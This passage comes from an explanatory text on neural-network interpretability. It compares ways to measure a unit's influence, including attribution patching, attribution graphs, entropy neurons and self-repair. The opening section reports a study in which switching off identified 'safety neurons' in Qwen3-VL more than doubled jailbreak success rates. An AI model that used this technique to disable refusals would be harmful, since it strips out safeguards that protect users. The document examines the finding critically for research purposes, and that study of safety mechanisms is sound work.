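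In one study, researchers scored each unit by averaging its value over a set of harmful requests in ten languages, multiplying the average by the unit's output weights and taking the length of the resulting vector. In each layer, they selected the 3% of units with the highest scores, then dropped any that also scored in the top 3% on harmless inputs. They called the remaining units safety neurons. To test these neurons, they switched them off in Qwen3-VL, a model with 8 billion parameters that accepts images and text, and compared the result with switching off random units from the same layers.

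| Units switched off | Attacks that succeed, harm mainly in image | Attacks that succeed, harm mainly in text | Maths score | Image-and-text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 19.6% | 67.7 | 66.6 |
| Random units | 26.1% | 20.7% | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Safety neurons | 51.2% | 58.4% | 69.2 | 66.1 |

This is good evidence that the procedure finds units the model's refusals depend on, but weaker evidence for the score itself, because the procedure also filters out units that respond to harmless inputs. Random units are also an easy comparison, since most probably have low values on these requests. A stricter comparison would use units that scored equally high on harmful requests but also responded to harmless ones.

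The retraining results are less impressive. When Shi and colleagues trained only the safety neurons to refuse, attack success rates fell to 6.2% for images and 5.5% for text. Training the same number of random units lowered the rates to 7.7% and 7.3%, which is 94% and 87% of the reduction achieved with the safety neurons. These figures suggest that random units are nearly as good to train, although Shi and colleagues call the safety neurons "irreplaceable" targets for training.

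The score avoids the rescaling problem. In a gated unit, multiplying the input weights that bypass the activation function by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 changes neither the network's output nor the score. However, averaging before taking the length can give an active unit a low score. A gated unit that is 2 on half the requests and −2 on the other half averages zero, so it scores zero even though it writes to the stream every time. The score also doesn't account for anything after the unit, so a vector gets the same score whether or not later layers use it.

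### Attribution patching

Gradients do take the later layers into account. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two similar prompts, such as one with a name swapped. The researcher then copies one component's value from the second run into the first and measures the change in the output. Doing this for every component takes one run each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass:

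estimated effect = gradient × change in the component's value

When the new value is zero, this estimate equals the value times gradient score from the removal experiments, apart from its sign. For a plain ReLU network, the lemma on z limits the estimate to z times the size of the change. The true effect has the same limit but can still differ greatly from the estimate.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared attribution patching's estimates with the true effects for the connections in a language model and found an R² of only 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, which the paper interprets as attribution patching overstating effects about twofold. But if this is an ordinary least-squares line, the two figures imply that the estimates and the true effects vary by almost the same amount, so the low slope may come mostly from the weak correlation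 rather than from a consistent overestimate. Attribution patching did clearly overestimate the effect of one outlying connection, because the effect levelled off as the connection's value moved towards its replacement.

Missing an important component can be worse than overrating an unimportant one, because researchers may never check the one they missed. *AtP\** (2024) identifies two ways attribution patching can miss important components. The first is saturated attention. Suppose a token attends to two earlier tokens with attention scores of 10 and 0. Softmax gives the first token 99.995% of the attention, and the slope of that share with respect to its score is only 0.000045. If a patch lowers the first score by 20, attribution patching predicts that the share will fall by 0.0009, but it actually falls by 0.9999. The proposed fix is to recompute the softmax exactly and use gradients only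 for the steps after it.

The second is cancellation, as with unit A in the earlier example network. At A = B = C = 1, A's paths through P and Q cancel, so attribution patching estimates A's effect as zero, although removing A lowers the output by 1. AtP\* handles such cases by randomly dropping parts of the backward pass. Dropping the path through Q makes the gradient 2, which shows that A matters.

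A true upper limit cannot miss a component in this way. For A, the limit is z, which is 4. For the attention share, the steepest possible slope is one quarter, so a change of 20 in the score gives a limit of 5. Both limits are far too high, but neither is low enough to make the component look safe to ignore.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to curvature in the network after the component. If M(a) is the output score as a function of the component's value a, and δ is the change in that value, then

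true effect = gradient × δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. For example, if M(a) = a − a²/4 and a rises from 0 to 2, the gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 2. The second derivative is −½, which makes the correction −1 and gives the true effect, 1. The correction is half the size of the estimate, and Zhang and Wang use this ratio as a warning sign. When the ratio approaches 1, the estimate may have the wrong sign.

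For each component, the correction takes about three times as much computation as one backward pass, so they propose correcting only components with high ratios. When the change is large, they split it into several steps. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Correcting only for the curvature of the component's own activation function made the estimates worse than no correction, with errors above 750%. Across three model families, that local curvature had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network. This is further evidence that a component's own properties reveal little about its influence.

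The correction relies on smooth functions, so it would not help with unit A, where every second derivative is zero. Another approach is to measure some effects exactly and learn from the errors in their estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a test on GPT-2. They also found that many components' errors on a given prompt had the same sign. Their method measures a small sample of components exactly, adds the sample's median error to the other estimates, and uses the remaining measurements to check the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computation only to check the largest estimates.

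The errors were also similar from one prompt to the next. On prompts that test factual knowledge, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in estimates of a component's average effect by 75% to 79%. Zhang and colleagues caution that a circuit may not behave as expected even when the estimates for its individual components are accurate, because the components may interact.

### Summing paths on one prompt

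The modern measure most similar to z comes from attribution graphs, which are diagrams of a language model's computation. To make them, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP blocks. It has millions of units called features, but only about a hundred are active for each token. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as the word "digital" or a sum that ends in 5.

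For each prompt, the method holds the attention shares and normalisation divisors at their original values and adds error terms wherever the transcoder's imitation is imperfect. Every feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Each contribution is an edge in the graph, equal to the earlier feature's value times a weight.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers need a way to decide which parts to keep. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node, so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source, then A² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total over paths of every length is

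B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The sum is finite because edges only lead forward. A node's influence is its entry in the output's row of B. If there are several output tokens, the method averages their rows, weighting each row by its token's probability.

Suppose a feature S contributes 4 to a feature T and 1 directly to the output Y, and T contributes −3 to Y. S is T's only input, so its share there is 1. At Y, the shares are 1/4 for S and 3/4 for T. The matrix A is therefore:

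| Target | From S | From T | From Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

The only two-step path, from S through T to Y, has strength 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. Adding this to the direct edge gives S an influence of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, while T has 0.75. (The published pseudocode multiplies B by the output weights from the wrong side. Taken literally, it would give every node in this example an influence of zero.)

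Like z, this influence sums absolute products over paths, but it describes one prompt, uses the features' actual values and ignores paths through inactive features. It also divides by totals, which matters when contributions cancel. Suppose S now contributes 40 to T and an error term contributes −36, so that T's total input is still 4. The limit based on z, which is the absolute path product times the value of S, rises from 4 to 31, while the influence of S falls from 1 to 0.64. Removing S changes the output by 2 in both cases, because T turns off.

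Division therefore prevents the growth with depth that makes z so loose, but the result is no longer a bound. It is closer to the modified version of Garson's algorithm that Ding and colleagues adopted, but rescaling does not affect it because it uses contributions instead of weights.

Influence can still rank units wrongly. When A, B and C all equal 1 in the network, it gives A 59%, B 30% and C 11%, although removing B changes the output twice as much as removing A. As with z, taking absolute values hides the cancellation between A's two paths.

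### How well influence predicts interventions

Ameisen and colleagues tested the measure on 20 prompts by removing each feature in turn and recording how far the model's predicted probabilities moved. Influence predicted these changes better than a feature's direct edge to the output did, and both predicted them better than the feature's value alone. They also compared one feature's influence on another with how much the second changed when they removed the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical order.

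The experiment somewhat favours the graph. The researchers kept the attention shares fixed during the interventions, as the graph assumes. They acknowledge that this nearly guarantees agreement for direct connections, so the real test is whether the graph predicts effects that pass through other features. They also removed features only over a limited range of layers.

A broader test compared how the original model and its replacement responded to the same disturbances. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences built up from layer to layer, and the size of the changes became especially unreliable. The researchers often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its value, instead of setting it to zero, to produce a visible effect.

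For choosing what to display, the measure works well. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the computation that the graph explains by only about 20%. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, the results were:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
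| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than from errors or pruned nodes, so it does not test the graph against the original model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies the same kind of pruning to the Qwen-3 models, starting from the 7,500 most influential features. Building a graph takes a few seconds to two minutes, depending on the model.

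The method fails on some prompts because it does not explain attention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)". It does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depends on which tokens the model attends to. Zhang and Wang also warn that features switch on at a threshold, which adds a source of curvature that their work on attribution patching did not measure.

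### Large weights with little effect

The transcoder also allows a direct test of whether weights alone, without data, indicate influence. Ameisen and colleagues multiply one feature's output weights by a later feature's input weights and call the product a virtual weight, which is the same for every prompt. In their 18-layer model, many of the largest virtual weights connect features with no apparent relationship. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a considerable share connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Such a connection probably has no effect on ordinary text, even though its weight is large.

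Millions of features in a large language model share a residual stream that has far fewer dimensions, so nearly all of them overlap slightly. A sum over all paths includes every one of these accidental connections. This is the same problem as with the later unit that never turns on, but on a much larger scale.

Activation data can remove much of this interference. Weighting each connection by how strongly its two features were active together made many more of the top connections interpretable, though it also moved some connections with tiny weights up the ranking. Restricting the analysis to features active on two-digit addition problems also left mostly connections that made sense, such as those from features for adding 6 and 9 to features for sums that end in 5.

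Entropy neurons are a different kind of counterexample. They have unusually large output weights, but the unembedding maps their output vectors almost to zero, so they have little direct effect on any token's score. They influence the output through the final normalisation instead. Researchers have found them in GPT-2 and in several larger models.

Suppose the stream has two numbers. Only the first directly affects the scores, and one token's lead over its rival is twice the first number after normalisation. If the stream is (3, 0), its root mean square is 2.12, so the first number becomes 1.41 and the lead is 2.83. The model then gives the leading token a probability of 94%. If an entropy neuron adds 4 to the second number, the root mean square rises to 3.54 and the lead shrinks to 1.70. The same token still leads, but its probability falls to 85%.

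Different measures give this neuron very different scores. Its activation times output norm is 4, larger than anything else in the stream. Multiplying the weights through the unembedding while leaving out normalisation gives zero, so z would not be a valid limit here. Attribution graphs also miss the effect, because they hold the normalisation divisor fixed. Removing the neuron would change the probabilities but not the accuracy, since the top token stays the same. Whether the neuron counts as influential therefore depends on whether the researcher cares about the model's confidence or only about its answer.

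### Later layers that compensate

Removing a component can also have less effect than its contribution suggests, because the rest of the model adjusts. Normalisation alone causes some of this self-repair. Suppose the stream is (6, 4) and one unit supplies 3 of the 6. The first number is 1.18 after normalisation. Removing the unit makes the stream smaller, which lowers the divisor, so the number falls to 0.85. It would have fallen to 0.59 with the original divisor, so normalisation has undone 44% of the loss.

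Later layers can also respond to the change. *The Hydra Effect* found that when one attention layer of a language model was removed, another often compensated. Late MLP layers, which usually lowered the score of the most likely token, lowered it less after the removal. The models had been trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so training with missing units cannot explain the effect. Ameisen and colleagues mention a related difficulty with their graphs, which normally leave out features that are inactive on the original prompt. Those features may switch on after a removal and dampen its effect.

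Self-repair is consistent with the gradient bound in a network where the bound holds. The compensating layers lie on paths from the component to the output, and their contributions have the opposite sign. This is another form of cancellation that absolute values ignore, so self-repair makes z looser and can also make the effect of removing the component small.

It also makes a small removal effect hard to interpret. In Mixtral, removing any of seven experts in an early layer did not significantly change accuracy. Those experts may have contributed little, or other parts of the model may have compensated for their removal. An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by removing a component while holding all the later layers' outputs at their original values. If the token scores change much more than they did when the later layers were free to respond, the component was contributing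 and the later layers had compensated for its loss.
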